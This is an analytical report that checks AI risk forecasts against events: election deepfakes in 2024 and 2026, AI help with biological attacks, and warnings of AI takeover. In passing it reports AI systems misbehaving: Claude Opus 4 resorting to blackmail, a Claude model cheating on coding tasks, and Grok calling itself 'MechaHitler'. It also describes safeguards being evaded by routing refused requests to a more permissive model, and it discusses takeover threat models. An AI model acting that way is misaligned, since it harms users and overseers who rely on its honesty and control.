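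## Election deepfakes in 2024 and 2026

Predictions about elections are easier to check than predictions about nuclear war, because elections happen on known dates and a nuclear war might leave few people to study it. Before the elections of 2024, many experts warned that deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images, videos or voices) could mislead voters and perhaps change who won. Researchers and reporters found no sign of this in 2024, and reporters found none again after the American midterms of November 2026. In between, American campaigns' spending on promoting AI-generated ads grew more than 3,000-fold, so the second result is much better evidence than the first, at least about ads.

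### What people predicted for 2024

The World Economic Forum (2024) issued the best-known warning in January of that year. It called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said that AI was "amplifying manipulated and distorted information that could destabilize societies".

The ranking measured how severe the risks would be, not how likely they were. It came from a survey in which 1,490 experts rated risks over one, two and ten years, according to IISD, a sustainable development think tank. The experts ranked misinformation first only over two years. For 2024 itself, they ranked it second, behind extreme weather (Shepparton News, 2024). The ranking covered all false information, whether or not AI had produced it.

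The harm described in the Forum's report was also vague. ASIS International's *In a Vital Election Year, Disinformation Woes Top the Chart* quotes the report's prediction that foreign and domestic actors would use false information to widen social and political divides. Testing that prediction would require measuring division and separating AI's contribution from other causes, so a smooth election could not refute it.

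Other experts gave more concrete warnings. They said deepfakes could deter people from voting or show candidates saying things they never said, and that AI could make foreign influence operations faster and cheaper (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*). They gave no probabilities for these outcomes.

Before Britain's general election of July 2024, the Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for AI, reported AI interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, according to TechInformed. It thought the effect on particular results was limited, and worried more about a "degraded and polarised information space".

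Two sceptics, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had also gone on record beforehand, predicting that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse". They argued that the hard part of spreading a falsehood is getting people to see it, and that AI makes falsehoods easier to produce but not to distribute.

### What researchers counted

Kapoor and Narayanan later checked their prediction against WIRED magazine's list of known uses of AI in the 2024 elections around the world. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they sorted all 78 cases by apparent intent. In 39 of them, nobody seemed to be trying to deceive anyone. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, perhaps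 by hiring a voice actor or a photo editor, would have cost at most a few hundred dollars in each case.

Making a fake without AI is cheap for one but expensive for a thousand. A New Orleans street magician used AI to clone President Joe Biden's voice for a call that told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary, and he said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. The cost estimates show that AI was unnecessary for the fakes people made in 2024, but they show much less about what a campaign could do by making fakes in bulk.

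The list is also short. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may have many gaps, though a similar list from the German Marshall Fund has only 133 entries. Brookings found that its own database and three others each held fewer than 100 examples a few months before the presidential election. A Purdue University team, which also collected posts by ordinary users, had just under 500 examples going back to 2017, and Brookings thought even this was far from representative.

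Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British campaign (IET, 2024) and 11 more in the French and European Parliament elections (Carter, *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*). They concluded that these 27 cases had not meaningfully affected the results. But this count leaves out fakes that reached a small group of voters in private messages and any that were too convincing for anyone to recognise. The researchers also worried that voters might take realistic satire for real (Europarabct).

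Ratios are more reliable than raw counts if the people counting miss each kind of item equally often. The News Literacy Project, an American charity that documented false claims about the US election, found seven times as many "cheap fakes" as AI-generated items. (A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, such as a speech slowed down so that the speaker sounds drunk.) In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. Meta said that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. These figures probably understate AI's share, because a convincing deepfake is harder to spot than a slowed-down speech. But at a ratio of seven to one, AI items would outnumber cheap fakes only if the people counting were more than seven times as likely to catch a cheap fake as an AI item.

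None of these figures measures an effect on votes. A single deepfake might decide an election if it appeared at the right moment, even if a thousand others changed nobody's mind. Daniel Schiff, who worked on the Purdue database, told Tuquero that no "massive eleventh hour campaign" of deepfakes took place in the United States in 2024. The fake Biden call did not appear to make much difference to the primary, according to the Ash Center at Harvard.

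### Four explanations for a quiet year

One explanation was that the tools were poor. The New York Times' *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) describes Civox, a company that made hundreds of thousands of AI phone calls for about a dozen campaigns. Fewer than one person in ten picked up, and most of those who answered one candidate's calls hung up within seconds. But people were just as reluctant to answer automated calls with a human voice, so these results are better evidence that robocalls are ineffective than that the AI was poor.

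A second reason was that campaigns were cautious. Who Targets Me's *Why didn’t AI 'happen’ in 2024’s elections?* argues that most campaigns would not risk their reputations on tools they could not reliably control. PolitiFact describes a November 2025 study in which campaigns were still wary of a backlash from the media and the public.

Others credited new laws and safeguards. Sixteen American states passed laws on AI in elections, federal regulators banned AI voices in robocalls within days of the fake Biden call, and Meta's and OpenAI's tools blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. Schiff thought such precautions had mattered. The blocked requests are the best evidence for this because they show a safeguard working. But many of them may have been meant as jokes, and people who wanted to deceive could try another tool.

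Finally, voters may be hard to persuade. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that false claims mostly reach people who already agree with them, so additional false claims only compete for the same audience.

All four explanations fit a quiet 2024. They lead to different expectations about a later election with better tools and heavier use:

| Main reason for the quiet in 2024 | What to expect as tools improve | What happened in 2026 |
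|---|---|---|
| Poor tools | Campaigns use AI more, and it starts to sway voters | Much more use, no visible effect on results |
| Cautious campaigns | The same, once the caution fades | Much more use, no visible effect on results |
| New laws | Deceptive use stays rare while the laws hold | More states had laws, and use grew anyway |
| Voters who are hard to persuade | Heavy use makes little difference | No visible effect on results |

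Several reasons could have applied at once. If the tools were poor and voters were also hard to persuade, improving the tools would change nothing. The table therefore tests whether each reason alone was enough to explain why the predicted harm did not occur.

### The midterms of 2026

By 2026 most of the obstacles had shrunk. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that AI tools were improving at a "breakneck pace", that no federal rule limited AI in political messages, and that Meta and X had replaced professional fact-checkers with notes written by users. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told PolitiFact that President Trump's own use of AI images had made the practice seem normal.

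The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads by May 2026, with about $20 million behind them, and 164 by early September, with just under $80 million (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) put the count in October at 220 ads and at least $137 million. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a final figure of $187 million. This was more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle, which was therefore no more than about $62,000.

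The Wesleyan researchers identified AI ads from disclaimers, news reports and their own staff's inspection, and used an ad-tracking firm's estimates of spending. They are sure they missed some ads. People may also have looked harder for AI ads in 2026 than in 2024, which would exaggerate the growth. But even if trackers missed 99% of the AI spending in 2024 and none in 2026, spending would still have grown about 30-fold.

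Ad spending is a rough measure of exposure to deception. Some of the ads were harmless, like the video described by OPB (2026) in which Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, fights crime as a superhero and rescues a cat. Deepfakes can also spread without anyone paying for ads. In 2024, Trump posted fake images of Taylor Swift's fans supporting him, which would not have shown up in ad spending figures.

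State laws did little to limit AI campaign ads. More than 30 states regulated AI in campaign ads by July 2026, most by requiring disclosure, yet *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that over 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer. Many of those videos may have been legal, since much of the legislation covers only media intended to harm a candidate (FiftyPlusOne, *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*).

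Reporters then looked for an effect on the results and did not find one, both in Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) and in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026). James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won a Senate seat in Texas. About 90% of the AI ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, who suffered heavy losses.

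Neither fact shows that the ads had no effect. Talarico could have lost votes to them and still won, and the Republicans might have done even worse without them. The ads may also have driven voters away from their sponsors. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thought the Texas Republican Ken Paxton risked a backlash by using AI when he could have relied on his target's real words. But if AI ads could reliably swing elections, the party that ran nearly all of them should have seen some benefit in the results.

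### Why 2026 is better evidence than 2024

Counting by elections gives two quiet cycles, but if we measure exposure by money spent, about 0.03% of it came in 2024 and the rest in 2026.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that at the start of 2024 a reader gives a 50% chance to the claim that heavy use of deepfakes by campaigns can visibly swing a major election. Campaigns made little use of deepfakes in 2024, so suppose the chance of seeing no swing that year was 95% if the claim is true and 100% if it is false. Seeing no swing then lowers the reader's belief only from 50% to 49%. Campaigns used deepfakes heavily in 2026, so suppose the chance of seeing no swing was just 30% if the claim is true and still 100% if it is false. Seeing no swing again lowers the belief from 49% to 22%.

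This assumes that people would notice a swing. If they noticed only half the time, the chance of seeing nothing would rise to 65%, and the belief would fall only to 38%.

The result also helps to choose between the explanations for 2024. Poor tools, caution and laws might all keep campaigns from using deepfakes, but by 2026 campaigns were using them and paying to distribute them. That makes voters' resistance to persuasion a more likely explanation, since voters are perhaps as hard to persuade with an AI ad as with any other kind.

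People who said the predicted harm didn't appear in 2024 because the tools weren't good enough can say the same about 2026. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads. They may be right, but anyone who expected better tools and more money to be enough to cause the harm should now be less confident in that prediction, and should say how much better the ads must get before another election without the harm would count against it.

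### What the ads did not test

Close races are the hardest case. Suppose that an ad moves half a percentage point of the voters who see it. To detect this reliably, researchers would have to show the ad to one random group, keep it from another, and compare their votes. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

people per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share who would vote for the candidate anyway and d is the effect. With p at 50% and d at half a point, each group needs about 160,000 people. Nobody could detect an effect that small from who won. Yet if everyone saw the ad, the ad could reverse a race that would otherwise have ended 50.2% to 49.8%. The 2026 results are evidence against large effects, but hardly any evidence against one this small.

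Foreign operations are a different problem because they try to stay hidden. The spending figures cover ads that researchers could find, mostly from domestic campaigns. In 2024 the major foreign efforts relied more on actors than on AI. For instance, a Russian network staged a video in which a woman falsely accused Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, of a hit-and-run. According to CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro found little evidence in October 2025 that foreign campaigns had major effects or that language models were amplifying propaganda. But the Alan Turing Institute described more sophisticated fakes in the elections of 2025, along with attempts to reduce turnout and to feed false information to chatbots. Some small operations may still be undiscovered, though a large one would probably have been found by now.

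Experts now mention a loss of trust more than any other harm. The law professor Nathaniel Persily told Axios that the main danger is that bad actors can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, rather than that AI will dupe people. Politicians were already doing this in 2024. Trump falsely claimed that a real crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated, and Mark Robinson, a candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI for offensive comments that CNN had traced to him. Such claims only require voters to know that deepfakes exist, so ad spending is a poor measure of exposure to this harm.

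The damage is also hard to measure. After the 2024 elections, an interviewee described to NPR (2024) a polluted information environment in which "people just started to give up", and experts told CNA much the same in 2026. These are impressions, and trust in elections can fall for many reasons. There is no group of voters who have never heard of deepfakes to compare with the rest. The Alan Turing Institute's concern about trust deserves to be taken seriously because the institute raised it before the 2024 vote. People who predicted that deepfakes would swing elections and only now talk about trust have changed their prediction.

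### Persuasion by conversation

Voters who are hard to persuade with an ad may be easier to persuade in conversation with a chatbot, which can answer each person's objections. Conversations with AI can shift political opinions.

But an opinion about a single policy is probably easier to shift than a vote, since many voters have supported the same party for years. Voters can also refuse to have the conversation.

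Only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, according to a Pew survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). Bode and Groome add that people mostly ask chatbots for political facts and seldom for a judgement such as whom to vote for. Even on the very generous assumption that chatbots shifted the votes of that whole 8% by 20 percentage points in the same direction, the overall result would have moved by 1.6 points. A chatbot that slipped political arguments into ordinary conversations could reach more people, because nobody would have to ask for them. But if it moved opinion by only 1 point among the people it reached, it would shift the result by at most 1 point, even if it reached every voter. Shifts of this size could decide a close race but would not overturn a landslide.

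The 2026 midterms are good evidence that AI ads could not visibly change election results, even when campaigns spent heavily on them. Very few voters were exposed to persuasion by chatbot, so its apparent harmlessness that year is weak evidence about its effects, much as the harmlessness of AI ads was in 2024.

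## AI-assisted biological attack

Elections happen on fixed dates, but nobody knows when or whether someone will next attempt a biological attack. In a well-known warning, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might give many more people the means to carry out a large-scale biological attack. The three years ended in July 2026. As far as is publicly known, nobody had carried out such an attack with AI's help by early December.

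That looks like a failed prediction, but Amodei had forecast what AI would be able to do, not what people would do with it.

### What Amodei told the Senate

Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months testing whether AI systems could supply the specialised knowledge that a biological attack requires but textbooks leave out. The systems of 2023 supplied some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to supply the rest within two to three years, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Many more people might then have "the technical capability to conduct a large-scale biological attack".

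People who heard the forecast second-hand could easily miss its condition. The key sentence of the spoken testimony, as Fox News quoted it, does not mention guardrails and ends with AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* shortened the forecast further, to a fear that AI could be used to create bioweapons "in as little as two years". A reader who remembered only that would have expected bioweapons by July 2025.

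Even if an AI system can help with a biological attack, somebody must want to commit one, get that help despite any safeguards, obtain the materials and succeed in the laboratory. A forecast of capability can therefore be right for many years before anyone is harmed, and the absence of an attack is hardly evidence against it. Researchers can also check a forecast of capability more easily than a forecast of harm, because they can test the AI systems without waiting for an attacker.

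The forecast is harder to check because it was about what would happen without guardrails, and AI companies added them. Guardrails leave the knowledge in the model but can stop users from getting at it, so a fair test of the forecast has to use models without guardrails.

### Whether the capability arrived

Early trials found little evidence that AI helps people plan a biological attack. In a study of attack-planning tasks that OpenAI published in January 2024, biologists with doctorates who used GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher out of ten for accuracy than those with only the internet. For students, the difference was 0.25 points. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. The think tank RAND also found that people planned no better with AI than without it, but its participants used public models that often refused to help, so the result partly reflected the models' guardrails.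 *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, judged the research immature and often speculative, which is a reason to doubt the reassuring studies as well as the alarming ones.

Tests against specialists soon gave different results. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Only months earlier, the institute had surveyed experts and skilled general forecasters, and most had expected this to happen after 2030, at least five years too late.

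Someone who knows the answer to a laboratory problem may still be unable to do the work. In mid-2025 the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. The trial was a fairly direct test of Amodei's forecast, two years after he made it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) finished all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five).

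The median forecaster had expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of so few successes would have been about one in a million. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 40% with AI and 30% without, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. But the trial was much too small to rule out a modest benefit. If AI had doubled the success rate from 7% to 14%, a trial of this size would more likely than not have failed to detect it.

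Companies had to decide what to do before they had such results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections to keep the model from helping with biological and other weapons. It called this a precaution, because the model had done well enough on tests that the company could no longer rule out the danger. OpenAI took the same step in July with its ChatGPT agent, also without proof that the model could give a novice serious help.

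Neither decision shows that the capability had arrived. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its 2025 models, including Opus 4, were well short of being able to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research. The 2025 safeguards were mainly meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic says it can't give the same assurance for its current models because the evidence is no longer certain. In its 2026 trial, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although the assessors judged none of the plans fully workable.

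Amodei's forecast looks too early for novices in July 2025, and no one has established whether it had come true by July 2026. Anthropic is a poor judge of its own chief executive's prediction, so independent trials with newer models would be better evidence than the company's own statements.

### What people have tried

The clearest reported attempt comes from India, where in November 2025 police in Gujarat broke up an alleged plot to poison large numbers of people with ricin, a toxin. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an assessment that the main suspect, a doctor, had used search engines and at least one AI chatbot for research and had not yet isolated the toxin. Reports differ on whether the group made any ricin. Indian prosecutors charged three people in May 2026, according to News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026).

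This shows that somebody suspected of planning a toxin attack consulted a chatbot, but not that the chatbot made the plot more dangerous. An Indian defence institute cited by Alexe counted more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none with mass casualties, so we would expect a failed one in 2025 even without AI. Ricin also can't spread from person to person, and Amodei warned about large-scale attacks.

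Terrorists do use AI for other purposes. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) identifies at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. According to The Decoder, former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told a researcher that the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, but its use of AI "remains conventional".

Anthropic's 2026 report describes five cases of a different kind, in which working scientists evaded the company's regional restrictions and used Claude for research that could serve either medicine or weapons. One case involved plans for work at a military research institute. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not assert that anyone meant harm or present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber,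 a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report, calling them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". But Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. The published evidence does not establish that any of these cases was an attempt at an attack.

The cases provide more evidence about the guardrails. In one, Anthropic's filters limited a researcher to the company's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In another, a company reselling access to Claude built a system that sent refused requests to a competitor's more permissive model. So the condition in Amodei's forecast was met for some models but not others, and a determined user could choose between them.

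### What two quiet years can show

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The question excluded natural pandemics but appears to have included laboratory accidents, as the institute's later survey did.

| Condition | Experts' median estimate for the year |
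|---|---|
| As things stood | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The 0.4% in the last row is a reduction from 1.25%, not from 1.5%. The safeguards would also have to cover every leading model, which is difficult because anyone can download and alter some models.

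The estimates are for 2028, so no earlier year can test them, but they can illustrate how little evidence a few years without such an epidemic provide. At a risk of 1.5% a year, the chance of two years without one is 0.985², or 97%. At 0.3%, it is 99.4%. The likelihood ratio is 0.98, so a reader who considered the two estimates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 49.4%. Reaching a ratio of ten to one in favor of the lower estimate would take about 190 years without an epidemic.

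Even this assumes that everyone would recognise the harm. Anthropic points out that a deliberate release of a disease already in circulation would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak. Investigators might also never learn that an attacker had used AI.

AI had met the condition for the 1.5% estimate by April 2025, so forecasters who followed that estimate should have raised their figure for 2028 to about 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people later that year, before telling them the results of the Active Site trial, the median was still 0.3%. The groups were different, the question had changed slightly to include outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, and new safeguards may have reassured the second group. But perhaps a high score on a virology test seemed more alarming as a hypothesis than after a model had achieved it. In that case, either the first group overestimated what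 the test would show or the second was not worried enough.

### Intent and laboratory skill

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle. Alexe cites United Nations guidance that a terrorist group needs dangerous materials and a means of delivery as well as know-how. Alexe also cites experts who say that making a workable weapon still takes repeated hands-on practice. The Active Site trial supports the sceptics on laboratory skill, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. Sceptics can also point out that very few people want to start an epidemic, and that terrorists have mostly used guns and bombs.

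They are probably right that both obstacles keep the risk low, but AI could still increase it. Suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and AI raises that chance to 1%. The expected number of attacks goes from one a century to one a decade. If intent is rarer and only one person a year tries, both rates are ten times lower, but AI still multiplies the expected number of attacks by ten. The increase disappears only if AI fails to improve anyone's chance of success, for instance because everyone who tries still fails at the laboratory work.

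Two years without a successful attack would be likely in any of these cases. With ten attempts a year, the chance is 98% without AI's help and 82% with it.

The argument from laboratory skill is also weaker for people who already have some of that skill. A trained biologist may lack only a piece of specialist knowledge, which is what models are best at supplying. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, but they start much closer to success. Researchers do not seem to have published a laboratory trial that measures how much AI helps trained biologists, and we can't assume that the results from novices apply to them.

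### Evidence that would separate the two views

Trials of how much AI helps, usually called uplift trials, have already changed forecasts more than the absence of an attack could. Of the 65 people who answered Parry and colleagues again after learning the Active Site results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For the reader who was evenly split between 1.5% and 0.3%, the average risk would fall only from 0.90% to 0.89% after two years without an attack.

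The forecasters also said in advance that their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with 2026 models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without. They predicted a success rate with AI of only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A new trial could show within months whether they were too complacent, as the virology test showed their predecessors had been.

Synthetic DNA companies that check their customers and orders could help test the claim about intent by publishing how many orders they refuse and why. If almost no suspicious orders came from people outside recognised laboratories, even as AI improved, the sceptics' case would be stronger. A steady rise would weaken it, unless the companies had just begun to check more carefully. The same caution applies to AI companies' records. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states and found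 about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Without a similar search from an earlier year, nobody can tell whether that number is growing.

How far the plotters got is the most useful evidence from a disrupted plot. Their use of a chatbot is weak evidence that AI helped, because more plotters will use chatbots as more people do. In the 40 or so earlier ricin plots, the plotters generally produced only crude material. If plotters with similar training got much further with AI, that would be strong evidence of danger, even if the police stopped every one of them.

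## AI takeover: warnings whose deadline has not passed

Amodei's three years have passed, but the best-known dated forecasts of an AI takeover come from the autumn of 2026, and their earliest deadline is November 2027. In a lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and controlling what happens on Earth, as humans do today. Under his definition, anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the American military.

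Nothing like an AI takeover had happened by early December 2026. Critics say the people who warn of one have a record of false alarms, or that they have made their theory impossible to test.

### Who cried wolf

In December 2024 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a "crying wolf problem" among AI safety campaigners. He thought people were starting to discount the campaigners' predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". The charge is fair only if someone predicted that a particular model would cause a catastrophe, or that some model would do so by a date now past.

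In early 2025, a writer who shares the worry about AI looked for the false predictions that critics accuse worried people of making. None of the critics the writer checked had cited one. The writer then asked for examples on Twitter and received a few that came close, but none that were both specific and clearly false.

| Statement | What it claimed | Did a prediction of catastrophe fail? |
|---|---|---|
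| OpenAI, on delaying its GPT-2 model (2019) | People might misuse it, for instance to spread misinformation | No, OpenAI did not predict one |
| Open letter calling for a six-month pause (2023) | Companies should stop training the most powerful models for a while | No, it gave no date for one |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks (2023) | AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years | No, and the period runs to 2043 |
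| The Future Society, a policy group (2023) | Models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁶ calculations could threaten human existence if seriously misaligned | No, but the lower limit was far too low |
| StopAI, a protest group | Any model trained with more than 10²³ calculations risked sudden extinction | Perhaps, but the writer could not confirm that the group had said this |

The search was short, and the writer who ran it was not neutral and admits to setting a high bar. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them probably followers who already agreed with the writer. Still, critics had every reason to offer a good example if they had one, so the result is some evidence that prominent people have rarely made predictions that clearly failed. It is poor evidence about what people said in private or on web pages they later deleted. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People.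 This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. If that memory is accurate, the engineer was wrong, but about a precursor to catastrophe rather than a catastrophe itself.

The writer may also be too kind to Hinton and the Future Society. Each year after 2028 without such an AI would count a little against Hinton's forecast, so we can start judging it before 2043. Meta had released a model above the Future Society's lower limit before the group published its report. Asking for audits is not a prediction, but the harmless models above that limit do count against anyone who thought each of them was very dangerous. If fifty such models each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one altogether would be 0.5%, compared with 95% if each model's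 chance were 0.1%.

Roose's panel also heard a historical version of the charge from the investor Sarah Guo, who said that everything from trains to electricity had once seemed like the end of the world. The same writer looked into this and found Victorian doctors who believed that rail travel could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers who feared overhead wires after seeing a man electrocuted, but nobody who thought that either invention would end humanity. Some people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider would, but they were outsiders, and physicists could explain in detail why they were wrong. AI researchers disagree among themselves about whether AI could end humanity.

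Many of the best-known warnings are calls for precaution about systems that nobody has built yet. MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky and Soares lead, announced in 2024 that it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It believes that nothing less will stop future smarter-than-human systems from destroying humanity. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when this would happen. One writer sympathetic to these warnings did accept a deadline, and thinks it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity exists by about 2035.

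Yudkowsky gave no deadline for AI takeover, so he can't have missed one. But this lets critics make the more serious accusation that nothing could ever count against his theory.

### The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts about the AI systems people already use. They do not ask the pair to produce an unfriendly superintelligence, but they say the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it yields no testable predictions about existing systems.

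Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training leaves AI systems with preferences very different from human ones. Barnett and colleagues think this view does yield a prediction, and that the prediction has failed. Millions of people use these systems every day, often with new tools and in situations that never came up in training, yet they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies train chatbots to sound friendly, and that systems with many different goals could play that part. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about anybody. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence.

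Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of habitually maintaining that their theory had always allowed for evidence that seemed to go against it. They say the pair wrote about AI for years without predicting language models or expecting systems this capable to be so easy to make friendly.

This last accusation is the most damaging, because no result can be evidence for a theory that fits every result. The cookie example is less persuasive. A poisoner and a generous colleague might both bring cookies, so the cookies hardly change the odds. We dismiss the poisoning theory because we know a lot about colleagues and very few of them poison anyone. We have no such experience of superintelligent AI. The two sides disagree about how likely it is to have dangerous goals, and the example only shows what follows if we assume from the start that this is unlikely.

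Yudkowsky and Soares cite some evidence from existing systems, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, an earlier Claude model cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say we should expect such behaviour if AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues object that the behaviour is all too human, since Hitler was human. This is a fair objection to the word "alien", but it isn't reassuring. A commenter on a repost of their piece notes that a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, because their preferences would probably be selfish.

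Another commenter there argues that some of the dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable, so until then the case for expecting it has to rest on logical argument. The commenter adds that when researchers produce the behaviour in a laboratory, people dismiss the experiment as artificial, although it was only meant to show that the behaviour is possible. It is reasonable to worry about a danger because of an argument alone, but near-certainty is harder to justify, because a long argument can fail at any step and no experiment has checked most of the steps.

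### Two theories that agree about the near future

Defenders of the warnings also reply that evidence is comparative, meaning that it favors one view over another only where the two predict different things. For example, two observers might watch a dog in a burning room. One says the fire will spread and kill the dog, and the other says it will spread but the dog will survive. While the fire spreads, both have been right so far. If the second observer complains that the first has made no testable prediction, the first can make the same complaint about the second.

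On this view, people who warned of powerful AI have already predicted more accurately than those who thought such systems were impossible or a century away. It is too early to tell whether they also predicted more accurately than people who expected powerful AI and a good outcome.

No length of wait can disprove the claim that an AI catastrophe will come eventually, but a single catastrophe, which could happen at any time, would disprove the claim that none will ever come. Each year without one is therefore slight evidence for the second claim, because that claim could have been proved false that year and wasn't.

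When two theories are equally untested, readers should keep the odds they started with rather than treat the theories as equally likely. Critics reasonably ask how anyone could understand AI well enough to be more than 99% sure of doom and yet have nothing unusual to predict about the years before it.

Some defenders answer that the warning comes from how little anyone understands these systems, so we shouldn't expect detailed predictions. That ignorance is a good reason to be unsure whether we will survive, but it justifies being sure that we will die only if nearly all the goals a powerful system might have lead to disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares believe they do, and compare training to evolution, which produced humans with tastes that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues think the comparison fails because evolution can change only the genes, which hold far less information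 than a brain, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They therefore expect the result to stay much closer to what the trainers wanted. The absence of disaster so far can't settle this disagreement, but studies of what training does to existing systems might.

### Calm before the only try

Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will get one critical try. While an AI is too weak to kill everyone, engineers can test their ideas on it. Once it is strong enough, the ideas must already work, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure. This makes takeover a threshold risk, so someone who holds the theory should expect no takeover before AI is that strong.

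A correct prediction usually earns a theory some credit. This one earns nothing against the view that AI is safe, because people who hold that view predicted the calm too, and with more confidence. It can earn credit only against theories that predicted trouble by now. Suppose a reader starts by giving equal credit to three theories:

| Theory | Chance of no AI disaster so far | Belief before | Belief after |
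|---|---|---|---|
| One critical try | 98% | 33% | 40% |
| Growing danger, with disasters along the way | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| No serious danger | 100% | 33% | 40% |

The quiet years have made the theory of one critical try more credible, but they have also lowered the reader's total probability of danger from 67% to 60%. Supporters can cite those years as evidence for their theory over a more gradual one, but not as a reason to worry more.

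Barnett and colleagues also doubt that there will be only one try. They point out that many agents have some power but could not conquer the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not wipe out humanity. If AI systems spend years in that middle range, people can watch them fail and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to dragons, which will roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help.

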